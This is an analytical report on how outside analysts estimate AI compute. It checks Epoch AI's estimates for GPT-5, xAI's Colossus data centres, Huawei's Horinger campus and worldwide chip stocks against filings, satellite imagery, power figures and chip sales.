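The losses published a year later support the argument. GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5, had about the same loss as GPT-4, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Training methods improved between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 should have had the lower loss if OpenAI had pretrained it with as much compute. The known change of tokens doesn't affect this comparison, because both models came after it.

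The evidence is indirect. OpenAI may have trained a small model on an unusually large amount of text to make it cheap to run, which gives a higher loss for the same compute. The losses exclude reinforcement learning, so they support the claim about pretraining better than the claim about the whole run. They also don't show how large the difference was.

Epoch AI thought that GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 but probably used more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It estimated that only about $500 million of the 2024 total, or 10 percent, paid for the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research.

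The 10 percent share for final runs is a rough estimate. Epoch AI took total spending from press reports but estimated the cost of the final runs itself, and it compared the cost of models released from April 2024 to March 2025 with spending in calendar year 2024. If the final runs cost twice or half as much as estimated, their share would have been 20 or 5 percent, and most of the money would still have gone to experiments and other research.

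The $500 million is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's list. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, it would have bought 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the listed total for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Higher rental prices and other releases, such as Sora and o1, could explain part of the gap. But the spending estimate is probably based on a higher compute figure for GPT-4.5 than the listed one, which is another reason to think that Epoch AI underestimated the model's compute by relying on test scores.

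### Company totals and single runs

Some kinds of compute have become easier to observe. Epoch AI now tracks the total compute capacity of five leading developers, and their spending gives a second measure of growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Company-wide compute totals may be a better measure of a company's capabilities, since they include the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning that single-run figures tend to miss. They also avoid arguments about where one model ends and the next begins. They are probably more useful than another estimate of the size of Claude or GPT for judging which companies could train a much stronger model next year.

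Spending totals are little help in estimating the compute used for a particular model. At the rates above, $10 billion would buy about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for 70 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, in a year when most new Claude models took less than 10²⁶ each. An analyst who knew exactly what Anthropic spent would still have to guess how much went to serving users, how much to experiments and how much to each model.

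## xAI's Colossus checked against power, permits, images and a stock-market filing

A large AI data center is easier to measure than a model because its owner has to install turbines, substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The largest AI supercomputers hold more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

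Elon Musk's company xAI built two such sites in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk announced GPU counts during this period, and outsiders published their own estimates. SpaceX, the rocket company Musk also runs, acquired xAI in February 2026 and prepared to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, gives GPU numbers and megawatts for individual clusters, and SpaceX's executives face legal liability if these figures are false.

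### Musk's counts

Colossus 1 is a former Electrolux factory, and Colossus 2 began as a warehouse that xAI bought in March 2025. The dates for Colossus 1 below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and the claim about Colossus 2 from Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*:

| Date | Site | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100s |
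| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 GPUs: 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 GB200s |
| January 2026 | Colossus 2 | 550,000 Blackwell GPUs and 1 gigawatt of power |

The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and the GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell chips.

Epoch AI took its breakdown of the GPUs at Colossus 1 from Musk, so its agreement with Musk's total doesn't independently confirm that total. Its satellite images help check the timing. Construction started on 24 April 2024, and SpaceX says the first 100,000 H100s were online 122 days after work began, which would be 24 August. Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 of them were running on 11 August and all 100,000 by 2 September.

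SpaceX's equivalent figure for Colossus 2, 91 days, is harder to match. xAI bought the warehouse on 7 March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*, and Epoch AI thinks the first cluster came online around 19 October, 226 days later. SpaceX probably started counting at a later stage of the work, but doesn't say which.

### From GPUs to megawatts

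To test a GPU count against power, an analyst has to allow for everything else that uses electricity. A server contains processors, memory and network cards as well as GPUs. The servers need switches and management machines, which together with them make up the site's IT equipment. The building then needs cooling and lighting, and some power is lost in distribution. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses these formulas:

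IT power = number of GPUs × server power per GPU × 1.14

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak value of 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. If the GPU count is unknown, analysts can work in the other direction from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

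IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, floor area and the number and size of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling-water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

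Most of the method's other tests are weaker. Epoch AI found that its cooling estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values, but some of those values were themselves estimates based on chip numbers. It had also adjusted the model to fit them after its initial estimates had larger errors. Epoch AI now expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time, a much narrower range than the factor of three it allows for its best estimates of training compute.

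The largest known mistake came from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI mistook the fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. The method also fails at Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

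### Watts per GPU

The figures that SpaceX filed allow a direct calculation of power per GPU:

| Cluster | GPUs | Compute power | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first cluster | About 100,000 H100s | About 130 MW | 1.30 kW |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | About 110,000 GB200s | About 210 MW | 1.91 kW |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 2.00 kW |
| Colossus 2, next phase (planned) | At least 220,000 GB300s | Over 400 MW | About 1.8 kW |

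The last figure is the least exact because SpaceX gives only minimums. An H100 chip is rated at 0.7 kW, so nearly half of the 1.30 kW goes to other hardware. With Epoch AI's allowances for IT equipment and cooling, each H100 needs about 2.1 kW from the site's power supply and each GB300 about 3.2 kW. An analyst who divided a site's power supply by the chip's rating alone would get about three times the actual number of H100s.

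These figures are a good test of Epoch AI's power model, which relies on Nvidia's data sheets. The model's entries for Colossus 1 imply 1.22 kW of server power per H100 and 1.81 kW per GB200, about 5 or 6 percent below SpaceX's figures. Part of the difference may be due to definitions, because SpaceX doesn't say whether its "all-in power draw" includes the switches between servers. Epoch AI assumes it doesn't and adds 14 percent for them. If the switches are already included, Epoch AI's figures for IT power at Colossus 2 are 14 percent too high.

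The wattage also indicates that SpaceX must be counting single GPUs as GB200 "processors". Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two GPUs, so 110,000 of them could mean 220,000 GPUs. But SpaceX allows 1.91 kW per processor, and Epoch AI estimates that two GPUs would need about 3.6 kW.

### Did Colossus 1 have 230,000 GPUs?

SpaceX doesn't give a final GPU count for Colossus 1, but Anthropic did when it rented the whole site in May 2026. It announced more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, according to Epoch AI. At SpaceX's wattages, Musk's 230,000 would use:

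200,000 × 1.30 kW + 30,000 × 1.91 kW ≈ 317 MW

This fits Anthropic's statement, but so would a slightly lower count. With 190,000 of the older GPUs instead of 200,000, the total is 304 MW. The two counts differ by 4 percent, much less than the uncertainty about what "300 MW" includes.

The statement does rule out much lower counts. It also rules out reading 300 MW as the power for the whole facility, including cooling, because the servers would then get only about 188 MW, enough for roughly 136,000 GPUs in the same mix. Anthropic was paying for the GPUs and had reason to check the count, so its announcement is better evidence than Musk's posts. However, Anthropic may have taken the number from SpaceX.

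### Substations, turbines and batteries

The amount of grid power the utility had approved was a poor guide to how much power the Memphis sites used. SpaceX states that it brought both sites online almost entirely with on-site generation. An analyst who knew only the approved amount would have concluded that most of the GPUs could not be running.

Grid connections at Colossus 1 came later. In Epoch AI's images, a second substation was almost connected in March 2025. A third looked complete that September but had no visible connection to the building. Cables linked the two by February 2026.

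xAI filled the gap with gas turbines. It received a permit for turbines at Colossus 1 in July 2025, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, appealed it. The group's aerial images showed more turbines on the site than the permit covered, so analysts relying on the permit alone would have underestimated the available power. The group also used thermal images to see which turbines were hot and therefore running, because ordinary photographs can't distinguish a running turbine from one waiting to be connected.

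Colossus 2 gets its power from turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. In mid-May 2026, satellite images showed about 59 turbines there with a combined capacity of roughly 1.3 GW, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Mississippi's environmental regulator had issued a permit in March for 41 permanent generators totalling about 1.2 GW, but xAI had not installed any of them. The 59 visible turbines were all temporary. Adding the permitted capacity to the visible capacity would have given about 2.5 GW, roughly twice what was installed.

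Even a correct count of turbines gives only an upper limit on the number of GPUs. Operators keep spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance, and gas turbines produce less power in hot weather. Some may also be idle because they are not yet connected, as Epoch AI thought several were at Southaven in September 2025. At 3.2 kW per GB300, 1.3 GW could supply about 410,000 GPUs. The two clusters that SpaceX says it has brought online at Colossus 2 contain 220,000.

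The limit depends on the assumed overhead. With a peak PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4, the same turbines could supply about 475,000 GPUs. If a site also has a grid connection, a limit based on the turbines alone will be too low.

Batteries don't add to a site's sustained power supply, because they are charged from the same turbines or grid. SpaceX uses Tesla's Megapacks, which are large battery units, for backup and to steady the supply when demand peaks. A large battery yard suggests ambitious plans for the site, but analysts can't use its size to estimate the number of GPUs.

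### The dispute over the first gigawatt

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI responded with a satellite image and an estimate that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, as Tom's Hardware reported. Chips overheat without enough cooling, so the site could not have been running near 1 GW.

Musk's numbers were at least consistent with each other, since 550,000 Blackwell GPUs would use about 1.1 GW at SpaceX's wattages. His numbers seem to describe the cluster xAI intended to build rather than the one it had.

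SpaceX's filing largely settled the dispute in Epoch AI's favour. It gives about 1.0 GW for both sites at the end of March, more than two months after Musk's claim about Colossus 2 alone. Subtracting 317 MW for Colossus 1 leaves about 680 MW for Colossus 2. The filing lists 220,000 GPUs in the two completed clusters at Colossus 2. The planned phase would bring the total to at least 440,000, which is 20 percent below 550,000.

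The number of GPUs running in January is less clear. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts only the first cluster on 13 January and adds the second in its entry for 6 April. SpaceX says it brought the second cluster online in 64 days, but doesn't give a start date. If the 64 days began when the first cluster was finished in October, both clusters were running by late December and the total was already 430 MW. Musk's figure of one gigawatt was therefore too high by a factor of 2.3 to 4.8.

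The 350 MW of cooling lies between the two possible totals. If only the first cluster was running, xAI had installed cooling ahead of its chips. If both clusters were running, Epoch AI's estimate was too low by a factor of at least 1.2, which is within its usual margin of error.

The January claim of a gigawatt is also false if the figure includes cooling. Using Epoch AI's overheads, both clusters together would have needed about 690 MW, and the first alone about 335 MW. If Epoch AI is right that the next phase was complete by June, the claim was true by then with cooling included.

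### Which estimates came before the filing

The current figures on Epoch AI's Colossus 2 page are based on the filing, so they can't be used to test Epoch AI's method. The page lists IT power of 239 MW for the first cluster, 490 MW for the first two and 946 MW with the next phase. These are SpaceX's figures of 210 MW, 430 MW and at least 830 MW, each multiplied by 1.14.

SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, published months before the filing, provides a cleaner test. SemiAnalysis estimated that the site had about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX later reported 110,000 GB200s at 210 MW. The power estimate was 5 percent low, or 16 percent low if the cooling also had to serve the other IT equipment.

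The exact match on GPUs is less impressive, because SemiAnalysis also knew something about xAI's orders from Nvidia and may have started from a GPU count and checked that the cooling was sufficient. At 1.91 kW per GPU, 200 MW would support about 105,000 GPUs.

Epoch AI's June 2026 entry combines the filing with independent evidence. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, while the planned GPUs would need 946 MW. Epoch AI concluded that xAI had completed the expansion on schedule. The equipment was nearly enough to run the planned GPUs, but its presence doesn't show that they had arrived. SpaceX had said it expected to bring this phase online.

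### Why the parts don't add up to a gigawatt

The clusters SpaceX describes don't account for its total:

317 MW + 210 MW + 220 MW = 747 MW

About 250 MW is missing. Rounding could explain at most 50 MW of this, since anything from 0.95 to 1.05 GW would round to 1.0. The definition of the total suggests a better explanation. SpaceX calculates this "Nameplate Compute Draw" by multiplying the number of GPUs installed at the end of the period by their power draw, and warns that it "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization".

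The total includes GPUs that xAI has installed but that aren't yet running. The missing 250 MW is equivalent to about 125,000 GB300s, more than half of the planned next phase. xAI had probably installed them by 31 March without having the power or cooling to run them all. Epoch AI's April images support this, because they show the second large array of cooling fans only half complete.

Elsewhere in the filing, SpaceX says that the two sites "collectively provide" about 1.0 GW of compute power, and that it was the first company to deploy a gigawatt-scale training cluster. A reader who missed the definition would think a gigawatt of GPUs was in use.

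SpaceX's reported spending fits the 747 MW of identified clusters better than the full gigawatt, but it doesn't settle the question. The company's AI business, which includes the social network X, reported capital expenditure of $26.5 billion from 2023 to March 2026. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the identified clusters would have cost about $32 billion and the full gigawatt about $43 billion. But SpaceX leases some of its facilities and chips, which may not appear as capital expenditure, and it claims to build data centres for much less than its competitors.

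SpaceX's later reports show the same gap between installed and running GPUs. Bavto (2026) gives the company's nameplate figure for mid-2025, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives the one for September 2026. The table compares these with Epoch AI's most recent entries for the two sites at each date, divided by 1.14 to give server power:

| End of | SpaceX's nameplate figure | Epoch AI's two sites | Ratio |
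|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 400 MW | 244 MW | 1.6 |
| March 2026 (Epoch AI: 6 April) | 1,000 MW | 728 MW | 1.4 |
| September 2026 (Epoch AI: June) | 1,700 MW | 1,128 MW | 1.5 |

SpaceX's figure is higher in every row. It more than quadrupled in these 15 months, and at that pace the gaps equal three to five months of growth. Epoch AI assumes that chips usually start working about three months after they are sold, so a delay between installation and operation could explain much of the difference. In the last row, Epoch AI's figure is also more than three months old.

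SpaceX may also be counting GPUs in smaller data centres that Epoch AI doesn't include, or Epoch AI may have underestimated what the sites could run. Epoch AI's projection for early 2027 comes to about 1.64 GW of server power for both sites, and SpaceX reported more than that five months earlier. The nameplate figure is the better guide to how many GPUs xAI has, while the equipment visible from above is better for estimating how much computing it can do today.

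Cooling equipment can also be a misleading guide to chip counts in the short term. In September 2025 xAI removed some of the chillers at Colossus 1 while it installed larger cooling towers. Epoch AI lowered its estimate from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents, then restored it in November. xAI had probably not removed any GPUs, so someone counting chips from the September images would have undercounted by a factor of 1.3. If the lower estimate was right about the capacity in use, a quarter of the site's computing capacity was idle for lack of cooling or power.

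### From a running site to a training run

The size of a working cluster gives only an upper limit on the compute used for one model. When Colossus 1 had 200,000 GPUs online in February 2025, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of them.

xAI released its Grok-3 model that month. If the first 100,000 H100s had worked on it from 2 September until 17 February at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, they would have performed 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 80 percent of that, which leaves little time for experiments or failed runs unless xAI used some of the newer GPUs too. An analyst who assumed that all 200,000 GPUs had been available throughout would have got 1.1 × 10²⁷, about 2.5 times Epoch AI's figure.

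By June 2026, other companies were using much of the hardware. Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1, which had about a fifth of the two sites' combined computing speed, according to Epoch AI's figures. Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software, were also using part of Colossus 2. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok-5, at Colossus 2, but satellite images and power figures can't show how it divided the site between itself and its tenants.

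### Huawei's Horinger campus

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a similar estimate for a site with no comparable filing, the campus Huawei has been building at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's IT power at 170 MW and its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye (2026) point out in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that this computing capacity is about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2.

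Epoch AI went through the campus building by building. It judged that a building was operating when construction was complete and satellite images showed coloured streaks over the cooling fans, which indicate that the fans were turning:

| Operating by | Building | Added IT power | Added H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 | 83 MW | 40,000 |

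Turning fans are evidence that a building is in use, but they don't show how full it is. Epoch AI assumed that 76 percent of the server racks were occupied, which is the reported rate for the whole Horinger development area, not just Huawei's campus. If the true rate for Huawei's buildings is between 50 and 100 percent, the campus has between 53,000 and 107,000 H100-equivalents.

The occupancy rate probably also explains why Cottier and Bye say the campus has up to 286 MW for AI. Epoch AI expects the three operating buildings and a fourth, Building 2, to use 216 MW, which is 76 percent of about 284 MW. Comparing the 286 MW figure with the estimate for Colossus 2 would mean comparing potential capacity with capacity in use.

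The type of chip matters even more. Horinger has 18 percent as much power as Colossus 2, but Epoch AI believes it uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, which do much less computing per watt than Nvidia's. With Colossus 2's mix of chips, the same 170 MW would provide about 200,000 H100-equivalents, 2.5 times the estimate for Horinger. Horinger is Huawei's own data centre, so it very likely uses Huawei's chips, but the proportions of the two Ascend models are harder to establish.

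Epoch AI also had to decide which buildings were for AI. It left out the campus's North Zone because the cooling there didn't look powerful enough for AI servers. For the rest, it relied partly on Huawei documents describing servers designed for training and running large models.

Other estimates are little help. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published figures for the total capacity of China's data centres differ by a factor of 15. The country's biggest data-centre tenant doesn't file annual reports with US regulators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one way to verify future AI agreements, but it isn't an independent test because it draws on Epoch AI's data and its author had worked on the project.

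If Epoch AI's general margin applies at Horinger, the true IT power has an 80 percent chance of being between about 120 and 240 MW. That margin comes mainly from American sites, where permits and company statements helped Epoch AI correct its model. It also covers only power, so the range for computing capacity is wider because the chips are uncertain too.

Epoch AI expects Building 2 to start operating around 22 December 2026. New satellite images could soon show whether its fans are turning, but the number and type of chips inside will still be an assumption.

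## Chip stocks modelled from sales, filings and power

Satellite images can show how much power and cooling a campus like Colossus 2 has, but most AI chips sit in data centres that outsiders have never identified. To estimate how many chips exist worldwide, analysts start with the money that chipmakers earn. For each type of chip, they calculate:

chips sold = AI chip revenue × that type's share of revenue ÷ average price

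Analysts add up several years of chip sales, subtract the chips that owners have retired, and convert the rest into H100-equivalents. They then divide the total among the companies that own the chips and the developers that use them. Often revenue is the only input taken directly from company accounts.

### One quarter of Nvidia's sales

Nvidia reported $111.0 billion of revenue from AI computing products for the nine months to October 2025, or about $37 billion a quarter. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of this revenue comes from hardware, and taking 97 percent leaves $35.9 billion. Suppose that Hopper chips bring in 20 percent of that at $25,600 each, Epoch AI's middle price for 2025, and Blackwell chips bring in the rest at $40,000 each. A Blackwell GPU counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so the quarter's sales are:

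Hopper: $7.2 billion ÷ $25,600 ≈ 280,000 chips = 280,000 H100-equivalents

Blackwell: $28.7 billion ÷ $40,000 ≈ 718,000 chips ≈ 1.82 million H100-equivalents

Changing one assumption at a time shows how errors carry through:

| Assumption | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | Change in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.00 million | 2.10 million | – |
| Blackwell price of $35,000 | 1.10 million | 2.36 million | +12% |
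| Blackwell price of $45,000 | 0.92 million | 1.90 million | −10% |
| Hopper share of 30% | 1.05 million | 2.01 million | −4% |

An error in the assumed product mix shifts the estimates of chip count and H100-equivalents in opposite directions. A million dollars buys more Hopper chips than Blackwell chips, but less computing speed. An analyst who assumes too many Hoppers will therefore overcount chips and undercount H100-equivalents.

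Blackwell prices are hard to estimate because Nvidia sells most of these chips in racks of 72, along with processors and networking equipment. SemiAnalysis estimated the price of a GB200 rack at $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimated $36,000. Part of that money counts as networking revenue, which the calculation leaves out. Epoch AI used $33,000 to $42,000 per GB200 and says it chose the width of this range somewhat arbitrarily.

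The best test of Epoch AI's Nvidia model is Jensen Huang's count of 3 million Blackwell GPUs. The model estimated 2.54 million. If Epoch AI had the Blackwell revenue right, the average price must have been about $33,000, not the roughly $39,000 its figures imply. Epoch AI may also have split revenue wrongly between chip generations. Its model attributes about $126 billion to Hopper chips, while Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion. Moving the difference to Blackwell would add about 660,000 chips, more than enough to account for the shortfall, although Huang probably rounded his $100 billion figure.

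Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, although it thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years. The omission matters little while sales grow quickly. If the stock triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, chips more than three years old make up less than 4 percent of it, compared with about 12 percent if it only doubled each year.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google designs its own TPU chips and has mostly kept them for its own data centres, so there is no sales revenue to divide. Epoch AI instead estimates what Google pays Broadcom, the company that turns its designs into finished chips. Broadcom earned around $13 billion from custom AI chips in its 2025 financial year, of which Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google. It works out the price from the manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin:

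price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Epoch AI thinks the margin is between 50 and 65 percent. A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the lower margin and about $14,300 at the higher one. Uncertainty about the margin alone could therefore change the estimated number of chips by a factor of 1.4.

Amazon's Trainium2 chip is a cleaner test because Epoch AI published its estimate first. In early January 2026, Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of these chips. On 5 February, Amazon said it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8.

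Epoch AI had started from two large Amazon campuses linked to Anthropic, which it thought held about 1 million Trainium2 chips, and scaled up to a company-wide total. A later version of this calculation assumes that the campuses held 70 to 85 percent of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. This gives a total of 1.9 million chips, still well above Amazon's figure. If Epoch AI counted the chips at the campuses correctly, the campuses held nearly three-quarters of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, but the model implies a share of little more than half. Epoch AI now relies mainly on Amazon's disclosure, so its current Trainium2 figure is no longer an independent estimate.

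The mistake nearly doubled the estimate for one chip but added only about 5 percent to the estimated world total. The surplus 1.1 million chips equal about 730,000 H100s, and Epoch AI had put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

A larger uncertainty is how many of the chips are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. Little detailed evidence exists on installation times. CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, reported a lag of about three months in early 2025 and said late that year that it had cut this to weeks.

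### Dividing the chips among owners

Nvidia says that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue in most quarters of 2025, but doesn't publish how much each one bought. Epoch AI divides the total using analysts' estimates, mainly from Bloomberg and the market research firm Omdia. It then adds 3 to 6 percent to the biggest buyers' chip counts, because they probably pay lower prices. According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

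In late 2024 Omdia estimated that Microsoft had bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips that year, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI cites no confirmation or denial of these counts from any of the five companies. The Information, citing sources at Nvidia, reported that Microsoft was Nvidia's biggest customer in 2024. This supports Omdia's ranking of Microsoft first but doesn't confirm the chip counts.

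Meta came closest to giving a figure that could be used to check Omdia's count. In January 2024 it said it planned to buy about 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, 1.5 times Omdia's estimate. Meta never said whether it carried out the plan, and Omdia may have counted only part of the year. Epoch AI uses Omdia's proportions but not its counts, because Omdia's total for Nvidia was much lower than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's share for Meta, 11 percent, would give about 300,000 of the 2.7 million Hoppers it thinks Nvidia sold in 2024. This is closer to Meta's plan, but the plan doesn't show how many GPUs Meta bought.

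Capital spending can also be used to test the shares, though Epoch AI has already used it to adjust them. If Meta had kept buying 11 percent of Nvidia's output in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling proportion of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent.

### Counting known sites

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* took the opposite approach and compiled a list of about 500 individual systems from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches. Its researchers estimate that the list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. They compared their counts with public estimates and claims for the end of 2024:

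| Chips | In the dataset | Public figure | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H100s and H200s | 830,000 | 2.5–4.5 million | 20–37% |
| All Google TPUs | 95,000 | More than 4 million | Less than 4% |
| Meta's H100s | 149,000 | 350,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft's H100s | 118,000 | 475,000–855,000 | 14–25% |
| Google's H100s | 8,000 | 170,000 | 5% |
| Apple's H100s | None | 180,000 | 0% |

The coverage figures are approximate. For example, dividing the first row's counts gives 18 to 33 percent instead of 20 to 37. Meta's public figure is also the purchase plan that the company never confirmed.

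Estimating a world total from this dataset would require multiplying its capacity by between five and ten, so the result would be uncertain by a factor of two even if every listed system were correct. Totals for individual companies would be less accurate. Assuming 15 percent coverage, Meta's 149,000 known H100s would become about 990,000, nearly three times its public figure, while Google's 8,000 would become about 53,000, less than a third of Google's public figure.

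The scaled-up total wouldn't be an independent check on sales models either, because the researchers calculated their coverage from estimates of chip sales and production. The site count alone gives a rough minimum and shows where some of the chips are, which sales figures don't show.

Shares of the total are more reliable than the total, but only if the dataset covers a similar fraction of each country's computing performance. In the dataset, the United States has about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance and China has 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. The researchers think coverage is similar in both countries, but if it were 20 percent in the United States and 10 percent in China, the true ratio would be 2.5 to one.

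Missing systems are unlikely to be a random sample. Companies that rent out chips may advertise a large cluster to attract customers, but Google has less reason to describe TPUs it uses itself. Companies may also announce their biggest system and say nothing about smaller ones. Chinese owners may avoid publicity that could draw the attention of American regulators.

### Five developers at the end of 2025

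Estimating how much compute each developer can use requires one more division. In September 2026 Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90 percent interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
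| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were at the two Colossus sites, for which SpaceX and xAI have given GPU counts. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher figure of 635,000, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000. The estimate depends partly on how much of Colossus 2's second cluster was running by the end of December.

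Google and Meta have the widest intervals because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their chips. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI's central values are:

4.98 million H100-equivalents owned × 0.69 running × 0.46 used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The last number could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.67. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. That business also serves DeepMind's Gemini models to companies, so some of its compute belongs in the DeepMind total. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35 percent of the cloud business's compute and 57 percent of the rest. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40 percent of all Google's compute. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because DeepMind also needs compute to serve consumers.

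Recommendation systems, which choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram users, are the main competing use of Meta's chips. Epoch AI estimates that 33 to 81 percent of Meta's working chips went to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its evidence includes offhand remarks on a podcast that recommendation systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs, and a SemiAnalysis model that assigns about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the lab.

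Without this allocation problem, Epoch AI's estimates for these two laboratories would be about as precise as its estimate for OpenAI. It puts all of Google's working chips at 2.62 to 4.55 million H100-equivalents and all of Meta's at 1.31 to 2.29 million. The top of each range is 1.7 times the bottom, the same as for OpenAI.

A disclosure from Google or Meta might not settle where the boundary lies, because that depends partly on definitions. DeepMind's research may also improve Google's advertising systems, for example, and Epoch AI has no firm rule for dividing such work. Estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar but smaller problem. Cloud companies also run these developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI thinks including or excluding that compute could change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent.

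### OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total compute capacity year by year, though in units of electrical power. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Rounding affects the earliest figure most. The published figures show capacity tripling in 2024, but if each was rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, the actual growth could have been anywhere from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold.

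Converting power into computing speed requires assumptions about which chips OpenAI used. With Epoch AI's allowances for servers and networking, a megawatt supports about 690 H100s, or enough Blackwell GPUs to match about 1,210 H100s. OpenAI's 1.9 GW could support 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip was a Hopper, or 2.3 million if every chip was a Blackwell. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. It also allows a 10 percent chance that the 1.9 GW includes cooling, which would leave less power for chips.

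The estimate is based mainly on power figures, so they can't also be used to check it. Epoch AI partly checks it against press reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing that spending by likely rental prices gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, 6 percent below the power-based estimate. But for the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000, a difference of about 30 percent, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

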